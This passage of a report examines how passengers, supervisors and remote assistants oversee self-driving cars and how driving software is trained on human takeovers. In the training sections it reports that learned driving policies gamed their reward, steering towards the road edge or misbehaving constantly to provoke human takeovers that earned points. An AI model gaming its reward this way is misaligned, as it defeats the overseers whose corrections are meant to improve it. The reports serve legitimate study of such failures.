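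Other passengers are awake but poorly placed to help. A person in the back seat may see little more than the headrest in front of her and the street to one side. She has no training in the car's limits and doesn't know what it is about to do. Two passengers may give opposite instructions. Waymo checks a sample of its remote staff's answers and withdraws a worker's certification after a mistake, but nobody oversees passengers in this way.

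Her interest in arriving on time also affects what her advice is worth. Suppose the road ahead is equally likely to be clear or not, and a passenger in a hurry calls it clear 99% of the time when it is and 60% of the time when it isn't. If she says "clear", the probability that it is clear rises from 50% to only

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.60) ≈ 62%.

If she says "wait", the probability that the road is not clear is

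0.40 / (0.40 + 0.01) ≈ 98%.

The same impatient passenger's warnings are very reliable even though her permission to go is not, because she would hardly ever ask for a delay without a reason. The numbers are invented, but this difference applies to anyone who is keen to get going. A nervous passenger's permission would be more reliable than her warnings, but the warnings would usually still be worth following because slowing down unnecessarily does little harm.

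The ordinary controls in a robotaxi already reflect this division. A passenger can usually use a button or an app to change the destination, ask the car to pull over, or call a support agent. A button needs no speech recognition and leaves little doubt about what she wants. The car still chooses where to stop, and none of these controls lets her tell it that a gap is big enough. Feakins and colleagues report that carmakers have said they intend to bring language models into automated driving. Spoken preferences such as "slower, please" would be a sensible start, because the car can misinterpret one without endangering anyone.

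### When the passenger asks the car to break a rule

A passenger cannot authorize the car to break a traffic rule. If she asks it to go faster when it is already at the speed limit, it should stay at the limit and tell her why. If she tells it to run a red light because her husband is having a heart attack, it should still wait for the light, but it can change the destination to a hospital and connect her to a person who can send an ambulance. If she asks it to stop where stopping is illegal, it should normally stop at the nearest legal place, though smoke in the cabin would justify stopping sooner.

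Some remarks that sound like requests to break a rule are claims about which rule applies. For example, if the passenger says "That officer is waving us through" and she is right, the car can legally go, because an officer's signal overrides a red light. Her remark should prompt the car to look for the officer. If it can recognise the gesture, it can go. Otherwise, it should send a remote assistant the pictures and the passenger's remark. Similarly, "just go round him" behind the double-parked van gives the car a good reason to request help, but not permission to cross the double yellow line.

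Software can do part of this check. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes a method for training driving models in which one model extracts facts about the scene and a separate program compares each possible action with a list of traffic rules. The program records each rule as satisfied, violated or not applicable. A car could run a similar comparison on a passenger's request before planning anything, but the result would depend on the extracted facts being correct. If the software misses a no-overtaking sign, it records the rule as not applicable, and "overtake now" passes the check.

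Telling a language model to refuse unsafe requests is simpler but offers less protection. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues instructed their model to prioritise the passenger unless her request was unsafe, in which case it should explain briefly and choose the safest alternative. They acknowledge that the model still produced a path for every request, even when no reasonable action was possible.

You et al. included six exploratory cases in which following the passenger's instruction exactly would have been unsafe or impossible. Depending on the case, the right response was to refuse, fall back on something safe, or carry out a limited version of the request. Across 36 tests, the six models gave the right response in three, each time by refusing. None succeeded in the 24 tests that called for a safe alternative. LMDrive stayed safe in five of its six cases but correctly refused in only two.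 In the other three, it avoided the danger without giving the passenger a proper response.

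## Watching the car and stepping in unasked

Unlike a remote assistant, a supervisor gets no request from the car. She has to notice the problem, decide that the car will not deal with it, and brake or steer in time. Safety drivers in test cars do this as a job. Anyone who uses a Level 2 system, such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), has the same duty.

### How long a takeover takes

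*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a takeover into steps: the driver perceives a hazard or an alert, works out what it means, chooses a response, moves her hands and feet to the controls, and then brakes or steers. Takeover time runs from the hazard or alert until she first brakes or steers. The paper combines results from 129 experiments, with 4,556 participants in total, that reported 520 average takeover times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 45 mph travels 55 m in that time.

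| Difference between two conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with being alert (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Receiving an alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
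| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |

The last row shows that people often take longer because they have the time. The slowest average, 19.8 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds. The row on alerts matters most for supervisors, who often have to act without an alert.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may expect something to go wrong. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two members of the same team, also warned that individual drivers could be much slower than the averages, and that the analysis covered how quickly drivers took over but not how well. A driver who grabbed the wheel after two seconds but swerved into the next lane would therefore still count as fast.

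The supervisor also has little time to judge whether the car will cope. If a car approaches a stationary queue at 45 mph, it needs about 67 m to stop gently, at 3 m/s², but only 25 m to stop hard, at 8 m/s². If it normally brakes gently, the first sign of trouble is that it is 67 m away and has not slowed. The supervisor then has 42 m, or 2.1 seconds, to start braking hard if the car is to stop in time. At 30 mph she has only 1.4 seconds, and at 70 mph 3.3 seconds. She will often be too late if she waits for proof that the car has failed, but stepping in sooner means she will sometimes take over from a car that was about to brake.

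### Why a reliable car is hard to watch

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who was writing mainly about industrial plants. Her central irony is that companies install automation because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is working. The computer may process more information, and faster, than the person can follow, so the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

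Attention is the first thing to fail. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments and wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. She concluded that an alarm has to do the monitoring, which leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. Tesla drivers may have faced this problem. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating crashes in which the self-driving system failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles and could lead to a recall.

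The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, because more happens on a road than on a control panel. But drivers who trust the car can stop paying attention sooner. Around 2012, Google let some employees use its early self-driving cars on highways. They had agreed to watch the road and knew that cameras were filming them, yet some soon stopped paying attention. Google gave up on a product that needed a supervising driver and aimed for one that needed none. Its account is an anecdote without a measured rate, but the company had little to gain from a story that made its own system look bad.

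Better software can make the supervisor's job harder. *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (Hurd, 2026) describes a Tesla update that makes the software keep trying to recover by itself after certain errors, instead of immediately handing control to the driver. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York without a takeover, such errors occurred twice, and the software recovered both times. Fewer handovers mean fewer sudden demands on the driver, but they also give her less practice and more reason to trust the car. Bainbridge warned that automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

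Physical skills fade too, especially judging when and how hard to act. A formerly skilled operator who takes over may overcorrect, much as a remote driver does when the video is delayed. Zhang and colleagues found that people were a full second faster at their second takeover, which suggests how much practice can help, though part of the improvement probably came from expecting another takeover. Bainbridge recommended regular practice, by hand or in a simulator. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most training, but owners of Level 2 cars rarely get any.

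### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and video from a camera facing the operator, who was alone in the car.

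| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a bend, 74 m from the point of impact |
| 1.2 | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
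| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause to stop the car braking hard for false alarms and to let the operator take control. But the car gave her no alert when the pause began. If a collision was by then unavoidable, the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. The design therefore depended on the operator noticing the woman without help.

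The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. To stop in time, the operator had to brake fully within an estimated 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. That limit looks cautious, because at the braking rate the police measured, the car needed only about 22 m to stop, which puts the limit nearer 2.6 seconds. If the operator had reacted in 2.25 seconds, the average for urgent situations, and braked fully at once, she would have stopped just in time. At 2.72 seconds, she would have hit the woman at roughly 15 mph instead of 39. Attention would probably have saved the woman's life, but even a good supervisor would have had little time to spare.

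This operator was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely reviewed the videos from its own cameras. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green argues that the operator should not carry the main blame because so many routine laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. But boredom explains a wandering mind better than it explains watching a television show on a phone she had set up before the trip began. Green's argument is stronger as a criticism of Uber, which could have discovered her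 habit of watching the phone by checking its recordings. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

### Hands-free driving

Ford's BlueCruise also monitors its driver, but this did not prevent two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles in both crashes. *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered away, and that the monitoring missed glances away from the road. Ford replied that the investigators had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

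The San Antonio crash is the clearer example of failed supervision. The driver, travelling at nearly 75 mph, was looking for a charging station, probably on the navigation screen. Another driver had avoided the same stopped car. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, probably using a phone, and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, so the crash might well have happened without any automation. The NTSB also criticised Ford for letting the system run at that speed.

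AP's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel* quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, who called such systems "convenience features" and said that people using them are much more likely to look at phones and screens. AP does not give a figure for this. Her deputy, Michael Graham, said that some systems have trouble detecting stationary vehicles and that manufacturers mention this only in the owner's manual. A driver who doesn't know this expects the car to brake and loses the two or three seconds in which she could have braked herself.

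Crash totals are a limited measure of how well drivers supervise the car. Motorhead counts 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance between January and September 2026, and argues that crashes rose faster than miles driven. But Tesla's own reports show that the share of miles driven off highways also grew, from 36% to 42% over about a year, and city driving is harder. The totals also leave out every crash that an alert driver prevented.

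### Takeovers that cause harm

A supervisor can also create danger by acting. Before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator took control, steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, and hit a parked car. That takeover may still have been right, since a head-on collision would have been worse. Braking suddenly for a harmless shadow is harder to justify, because the driver behind has no reason to expect it. Of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in automated mode before Tempe, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the test car. The NTSB does not say whether the operator or the software had braked in these collisions.

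A driver who overrides self-driving software can cause a deadly crash. In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped down a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. As Condon reports, the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Why he did so is not clear from the report, and he may have pressed the pedal by mistake rather than deciding to take over. Either way, the software could not prevent the crash, because the driver's input takes priority at Level 2. A car could refuse full acceleration on a residential street, but the same rule might trap a driver trying to get off a railway crossing.

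### Replaying a takeover in simulation

After a takeover, an Uber operator had ten seconds to press one of two icons on a tablet. "Critical" meant a potentially dangerous situation, and "Autonomy" meant odd behaviour without danger. Her choice recorded only her opinion, since she could not know what the car would have done if she had not taken over.

Developers use simulated replays to estimate whether a human takeover was needed. They rebuild the scene from the car's recordings, start at the moment of the takeover, remove the human's input and let the driving software continue. The takeover was probably needed if the simulated car hits something, and probably unnecessary if it stops comfortably. Waymo has published safety figures that include simulated collisions of this kind alongside real ones.

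The main weakness of the replay is that other road users may have reacted to what the human did. Suppose a safety driver brakes, and a cyclist sees this and crosses in front of the car. In the replay the car does not brake, so the developer has to guess whether the cyclist would still have crossed. If the simulated cyclist is too careful, dangerous software looks safe. If he repeats his recorded movements, he may ride into a car that he would have avoided in reality.

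A replay that gives the software a correct list of objects cannot show what happens when the car fails to detect one. Replays also tend to start from moments when a person intervened, so they can miss failures that nobody noticed.

Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash show the value and limits of the method. Volvo used them to examine the reverse question of whether the emergency braking that Uber had switched off would have prevented the crash. It varied the woman's walking speed and angle to create 20 versions. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The result therefore depended on small differences in timing. Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

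A manufacturer's simulation of its own product is weak evidence by itself, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also repeated the scene on a closed course with the same model of car and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Few takeovers get a physical test like this, so judgments about whether one was needed usually depend on the simulator's assumptions. Running many versions of the simulation and reporting the share that end in a collision is more honest than giving a single verdict of "needed" or "unnecessary".

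### Monitors in the car, behind it and at a screen

A supervisor's position determines what she can see and how quickly she can act.

| Position | What she can see | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | The whole road and the mirrors; she also feels the car move | Brake, steer or accelerate at once |
| Front passenger seat | Much the same road ahead, but less in the mirrors | Use any stop control the company provides, or reach for the wheel |
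| Following car | How the car behaves in traffic, but not what it hides from view | Send a command, if the company has set up a link |
| Remote screen | The camera images, after a delay | Send commands within the company's limits |

Tesla has moved its robotaxi supervisors steadily further from the controls. Landymore reports in *There's Reportedly a Car Secretly Following Every Tesla Robotaxi* that monitors sat in the front passenger seat when the service started in Austin in June 2025. He adds that they sometimes had to step in to prevent a possible accident, and at times took complete control.

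The two earliest crashes under remote control show how badly the roles of safety monitor and remote operator can fit together. Engadget reports that a monitor was behind the wheel in both, but Landymore describes the seating differently. In the July 2025 crash, the monitor asked for help before the car hit the fence. If she was behind the wheel, she had a better view and faster controls than the person she called.

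In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced rides with no monitor "in the car". A passenger's video then showed two black Teslas following the robotaxi. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* notes that neither Musk nor the company had explained what the two cars were for, so it is unclear whether anyone in them could stop the robotaxi.

People in a following car are poorly placed to prevent a collision. At 30 mph, with a two-second gap, they are 27 m behind the robotaxi, which blocks their view of a child stepping out in front of it. By the time they see that the robotaxi hasn't braked, a command would have to be almost instant. They are better placed to notice slower problems, such as drifting between lanes, and to reach a stuck car quickly. Remote staff are no better at preventing a collision at traffic speed, since Tesla lets them drive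 a car at no more than 10 mph.

By August 2026, the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026). Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" in July, according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the total had passed a million by 3 September. "Unsupervised" here means without a monitor in the vehicle, so another car may have followed for some of these miles.

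Even at face value, the July figure is weak evidence that the cars no longer need supervisors. When no event occurs in *n* miles, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible rate at about 3/*n*, which for 380,000 miles is one notable incident every 127,000 miles. The count also depends on what Tesla considers notable. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that the robotaxis speed in active school zones. The agency put the affected fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and had not yet decided whether to investigate. If the claim is true, an attentive person in the driver's seat could have slowed the car each time. A count of crashes would miss the speeding unless the car hit someone.

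## Training the driving software on human corrections

A takeover leaves a recording of what the car was doing and what the supervisor did instead. Developers can train the driving software on these recordings so that it makes fewer similar mistakes. The simplest method is to make the software copy the supervisor, but this is fragile, and the corrections may be late or wrong.

### Why copying is fragile

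Suppose a developer records a careful driver for many hours and trains a neural network to predict her steering and braking from the camera images, a method called behavioural cloning. On the road, the network makes a small error and the car drifts 30 cm towards the kerb. The driver never came that close to the kerb, so the recordings contain no example of steering back from there. This makes the network's next action more likely to be wrong, and each further error takes the car into less familiar situations.

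Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast such errors can build up. Let *ε* be the probability that the network departs from the expert's choice at any one step, measured in situations that the expert herself reached, and let *T* be the number of steps in a drive. The first error can come at any of the *T* steps, and the network may then be wrong at every step that is left. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as

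*ε* × *T* × *T* = *εT*²

A network can do much better if it has also learned from situations that it gets into by itself. If its error rate in those situations is *ε*, the limit is

*u* × *ε* × *T*

where *u* is the most extra cost, at no more than 1 per step, that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *ε* = 0.001, *T* = 100 and *u* = 1, copying can lead to 0.001 × 100² = 10 mistakes per drive. Interactive correction can lead to 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, or one mistake in ten drives. At ten decisions a second, such a drive lasts only ten seconds. Over 100 seconds, the limit for copying rises to 1,000 mistakes in 1,000 steps, which is no guarantee at all, while the limit for interactive correction rises to one.

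Both figures are worst cases. In an example that Ross and colleagues cite, where each prediction builds on the previous one, copying leads to about 4.7 mistakes with these numbers. The lower figure holds only if the expert can recover quickly from any mistake. A person can steer back from a 30 cm drift in a second or two, so *u* is small. If one wrong action makes a crash unavoidable, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage over copying disappears.

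### From DAgger to human takeovers

The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's answers in the situations that the software reaches:

1. The expert drives, and the developer trains a first version of the software on the recordings.
2. That version drives, sometimes with the expert's action replacing its own at random moments.
3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each situation the car reached.
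4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new version on the whole collection.
5. The new version goes back to step 2. After several rounds, the developer keeps the version that performs best in a separate test.

If the car drifts towards the kerb in step 2, the expert supplies the missing example in step 3. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one version comes close to the *uεT* limit plus a constant that does not grow with the length of the drive. For a short drive, that constant could easily be larger than 0.1. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped (strongly convex) measure of error, which large neural networks do not have. In practice, DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game.

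On a real road, DAgger lets partly trained software drive while the expert turns a steering wheel that controls the car only some of the time, or never. People rely on feeling the car respond when they steer. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that constantly switching control between the software and the expert feels like a delay in the controls, which can make the expert overcorrect and spoil the data.

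In Kelly and colleagues' human-gated version, the software drives until the human judges that the car is in danger. She then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control when she is ready. Only her actions during these takeovers enter the training data. The method depends on a supervisor who can spot danger quickly, and the researchers advise against using it where people cannot.

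Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. A safety driver watched the road while a second driver, who could see the simulated obstacles, corrected the software with an extra steering wheel and pedals. Each method started with the same 10,000 recorded actions and gained as many as 10,000 more over five rounds. In the test, the copying software had one collision and left the road six times. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger had no collisions and stayed on the road. The test distances were only about a kilometre, and the researchers warn that the data are too limited for firm statistical conclusions.

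Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to set a danger threshold. The software consisted of several networks, and the researchers measured how much these disagreed whenever the human took over. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, cars that started with disagreement above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as cars that started below it. The researchers suggested using the threshold to switch to a more cautious controller. It could also be used to trigger a request for remote assistance.

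### Learning from the rejected action

HG-DAgger makes no use of the action that the human rejected. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, used it in a method called HACO. At every step, their system records the situation, the software's action, whether the human intervened and, if so, what she did. The software gets no points for progress and no penalty for crashes. It learns in three ways:

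- One network learns to value the human's action more highly than the action she rejected.
- Another learns to predict the future cost of interventions. Each takeover has a cost only at its first step, equal to 1 − cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two actions, drawn as arrows with a steering part and an acceleration part.
- The driving software shifts towards actions with a high value and a low expected cost, while still trying a variety of actions.

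The cost is 0 if the software's and the human's actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, for example if the software accelerates and the human brakes. The cost depends only on direction, so it is also 0 when the software brakes gently and the human brakes hard. Only the value network can capture that difference in braking force.

When Li and colleagues trained the software without this penalty, the car drove straight towards the edge of the road, because this forced the human to take over and her actions had a high value. When they used a flat penalty of 1 per intervention instead, the car never moved. People often step in slightly late, when the software may already be correcting its mistake, so a flat penalty can punish the right action.

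Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use simpler labels. The human's action gets +1 and the rejected action gets −1. These values spread to earlier steps because training moves each step's value towards the value of the best next action, multiplied by a discount. With a discount of 0.99, an action ten steps before a +1 has a value of about 0.90. The software learns to prefer high-value actions, including in situations where nobody intervened.

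Both teams tested their methods in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on streets the software had not trained on. One person supervised each of Li and colleagues' runs, and Peng, Mo and colleagues recruited five students with driving licences. The steering-wheel results below come from Li and colleagues, and the keyboard results come from Peng, Mo and colleagues.

| Training method | Human's controls | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Test drives completed | Crashes per test drive |
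|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error with a programmed reward | None | 0 of 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% | 0.73 |
| HACO | Steering wheel | 8,316 of 30,000 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| HACO | Keyboard | 19,200 of 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| HG-DAgger | Keyboard | 39,000 of 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| Proxy value propagation | Keyboard | 14,600 of 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |

Software trained only to copy 36,000 recorded steps completed just 1% of its test drives. Human takeovers prevented about 99% of the crashes during HACO's training and made it much shorter. But the finished software crashed about as often as software that learned by trial and error.

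HACO completed 83% of test drives in one paper and 14% in the other. The two papers used different controls, supervisors and lengths of training, and the keyboard result comes from a single run. The supervisor or the equipment may therefore affect the results as much as the algorithm does.

### Takeovers from real cars

More recent experiments have begun to use real vehicles. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a car learned on a real route while a person took over when necessary. Takeovers rose temporarily after about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the car completed the route without help. *Q-Advantage Integrated Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a 14% improvement over an earlier human-guided method on three driving tasks. The researchers then used their method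 on a real vehicle.

Some studies replace the human with a program. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based driver takes over for exactly two seconds when it predicts a collision. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also uses an automated expert. Using a program makes the experiments easier to repeat, but it removes the slow and inconsistent reactions that make human corrections hard to learn from.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from real human takeovers. It uses recordings of 11,162 takeovers by drivers and safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, covering the 30 seconds before and after each takeover.

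The software plans six seconds ahead. If the driver takes over late, two seconds into a plan, the recorded path contains two seconds of the car's mistake and four seconds of the driver's correction. Software that copies this path learns to make the mistake and then correct it. An unnecessary takeover teaches the software to abandon a good plan.

Ren and colleagues therefore build alternative paths for the six seconds before each takeover. They start the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and add the software's own 32 plans with random variations. A second network, the scorer, rates all these paths. It is trained to give higher scores to paths close to human and trouble-free driving, and lower scores to paths like the one the car took just before a takeover. An alternative replaces the recorded path only if its score is clearly higher, which happened in about a third of cases.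 The developers then retrain the planning part of the software on the resulting paths.

They tested the software in 587 difficult scenes, rebuilt from other takeover recordings. The numbers of scenes below follow from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed software | After copying takeovers | After training on improved paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.9% | 84.9% | 92.7% |
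| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.4% | 78.9% | 82.5% |
| Passing an obstacle with traffic oncoming | 49 | 40.8% | 38.8% | 51.0% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.6% | 63.8% | 72.3% |
| All | 587 | 70.9% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

Software trained simply to copy imperfect human takeovers had 26 more successes than the deployed software, and training on the improved paths added another 37. Copying did slightly worse than the deployed software in two types of scene, but by only five cut-ins and one obstacle, which is weak evidence of harm.

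The timing of the corrections seems to matter. The success rate was about 75% when the scorer's options included only a half-second shift, compared with 81% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Earlier corrections were not enough by themselves, because some of the shifted paths left the road. When the researchers removed the random variations of the software's own plans, the success rate fell to 73%.

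These results come from a simulator in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. All the scenes also come from takeovers, so the test cannot show whether the new software became worse at ordinary driving.

### Requests for help as training data

Remote assistance produces another kind of correction. Motional wrote in a letter to Senator Markey that path plans reviewed by its staff "can become high-confidence training data" when combined with the car's record of the scene. The company hopes that training on this data will reduce the need for help across its fleet.

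The exchange resembles DAgger, because the car's own driving creates the situation and a person supplies the answer. If an assistant rejects the car's plan and suggests another, the log contains a rejected and a preferred plan for the same scene, much as it would after a takeover. The assistant also has more time than a supervisor who must brake at once. An approval adds less information, because it only confirms the software's existing plan. Facts supplied by the assistant, such as that an object is an empty bag, can be used to train the software that recognises objects.

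Assistants can also be wrong. If a developer had trained on the agent's "No" about the school bus in Austin without checking it, the software would have learned to treat active signals as inactive. If a busy assistant approves bad plans without looking, training on those approvals would teach the software that the plans were good. Before training, a second reviewer could watch the whole recording without time pressure and correct such answers.

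Motional does not give results for software trained in this way, so it is unclear whether such training contributed to its falling share of requests about static obstacles. Aurora reviews recorded assistance sessions to improve its product, according to Interiano. May Mobility logs every proposal its assistants make and records their screens, but once a session ends it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to them. To learn from a wrong answer, a developer needs to know what the assistant saw, since the cause may be a poor picture rather than poor judgement.

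### What the recordings leave out

Recordings don't show what would have happened if the human had not corrected the car. Peng, Mo and colleagues met this problem when they tried to use +1 and −1 as ordinary rewards. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, calculates an action's value partly from the situation that follows it. The rejected action was never carried out, so no situation followed it. The researchers could therefore reward only the human's actions, and the software learned to misbehave constantly because this made the human take over, which earned more points.

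Attaching the labels directly to the actions solved this problem. The labels are still correct only if the human was right, and a takeover that ends without a crash does not prove that. Replaying the takeover in simulation gives only an estimate of whether the human was right.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, recommends recording what triggered each takeover, the action the software proposed, the action the vehicle carried out and the outcome. A reviewer can later use these records to question a takeover, but someone still has to decide whether it was justified. The survey also counts a task as assisted if a person intervened at any point, even if the software finished it.

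Ren and colleagues' scorer learns to mark down the car's path before every takeover, including unnecessary ones. In a test on 15,202 moments of human-like expert driving without takeovers, the paths it chose were on average 1.6 m from the expert's over six seconds, compared with 5.0 m for a random choice. This shows that the scorer can recognise normal driving, but the test does not measure how well it separates necessary takeovers from unnecessary ones.

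### When corrections make the driving worse

**Inconsistent supervisors.** *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations (2022)* points out that people act on what they remember as well as what they see, so the same person may respond differently to the same situation. If one supervisor passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, software that averages their paths will drive into it. Planning several separate paths, as Ren and colleagues' software does, reduces this danger, but it does not determine which habit is better when one supervisor waits behind a cyclist and another overtakes.

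Supervisors may not need special expertise. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, found that real-time human guidance improved training without specific requirements for the participants' skill or experience. Peng, Mo and colleagues warn that poor human behaviour will damage learning, but the appendix they cite contains a formula and no experiment with poor supervisors. The formula limits the rate of unwanted actions during training to

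*m* + *h* × *s*

where *m* is the rate at which the human lets an unwanted action pass, *h* is her own error rate and *s* is the share of steps she controls. If these are 0.1%, 2% and 30%, the limit is 0.7% of steps. It does not predict how well the software will drive afterwards.

Cars trained on human corrections can become overcautious, because supervisors usually intervene by slowing the car down. Li and colleagues found that their trained cars drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. Tests need to measure progress as well as safety, since a car can avoid crashes by barely driving. One car that never moved recorded 0.42 crashes per test drive, compared with 0.79 for a car that completed most of its journeys. Ren and colleagues' success checks cover collisions and invalid paths, so a car that waits much too long might also pass.

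**Learning only from interventions.** Suppose a car meets 1,000 pedestrians standing at the kerb, and a supervisor brakes for ten of them. Software that trains only on those ten cases may learn to brake for everyone at a kerb. Peng, Mo and colleagues tested a version of their method that discarded data from the software's own driving. It completed 33% of drives in the CARLA simulator, compared with 73% for the full method. Success also fell to 33% when they kept that data but let it outnumber the human corrections in training. The full method takes half of each training batch from the human takeovers.

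Training on the software's own driving also has a risk, because a developer may treat the absence of a takeover as approval. A supervisor who is looking at her phone won't correct the car's mistakes, and one who often speeds may never correct it for speeding. Takeovers become rarer when supervisors stop paying attention as well as when the software improves, and *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement if failures increase.

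## Whether giving advice counts as driving

A remote agent in Michigan wrongly told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. The agent had no steering wheel or brake, but the car drove past the bus after receiving that answer. Waymo and most other operators regard people in this job as advisers, while Philip Koopman regards them as sharing the driving. The dispute affects who may do the job, where they may work and who is responsible when they are wrong.

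### The two arguments

The operators' argument has four steps:

1. Driving means performing the dynamic driving task.
2. The automated driving system (ADS) performs that whole task, even while a request for help is open.
3. A remote assistant supplies information or advice, which the ADS can use or reject.
4. A person whose contribution the ADS can reject is not performing the task, so she is not a driver.

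Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, answered this argument in February 2026, the day after Waymo had made it to a Senate committee. His own argument runs as follows:

1. Recognising objects and events is part of the dynamic driving task.
2. A person who tells the car what colour a traffic light is has completed that part.
3. The car can be "in charge" of the task, as Waymo put it, without performing all of it.
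4. The person therefore fills a driving role, even though she does not operate the controls.

Waymo had also told the senators that an assistant's answer is "just one additional input". Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal has been just one input to a computer for decades, and the person pressing it is still driving. But traffic lights and police officers' hand signals are also inputs, and neither the light nor the officer is driving the car. Calling an answer an input therefore does not settle whether the assistant is driving.

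Whether giving advice counts as driving depends mainly on what it means that the ADS "can reject" the advice. Waymo's argument is convincing when the car can check the advice against its own sensors. It is much weaker when the car asked for help because its sensors had left it unsure, as in Austin. J3016 stipulates that the ADS performs the whole driving task, but that can't show whether the car would have caught a mistake in the advice.

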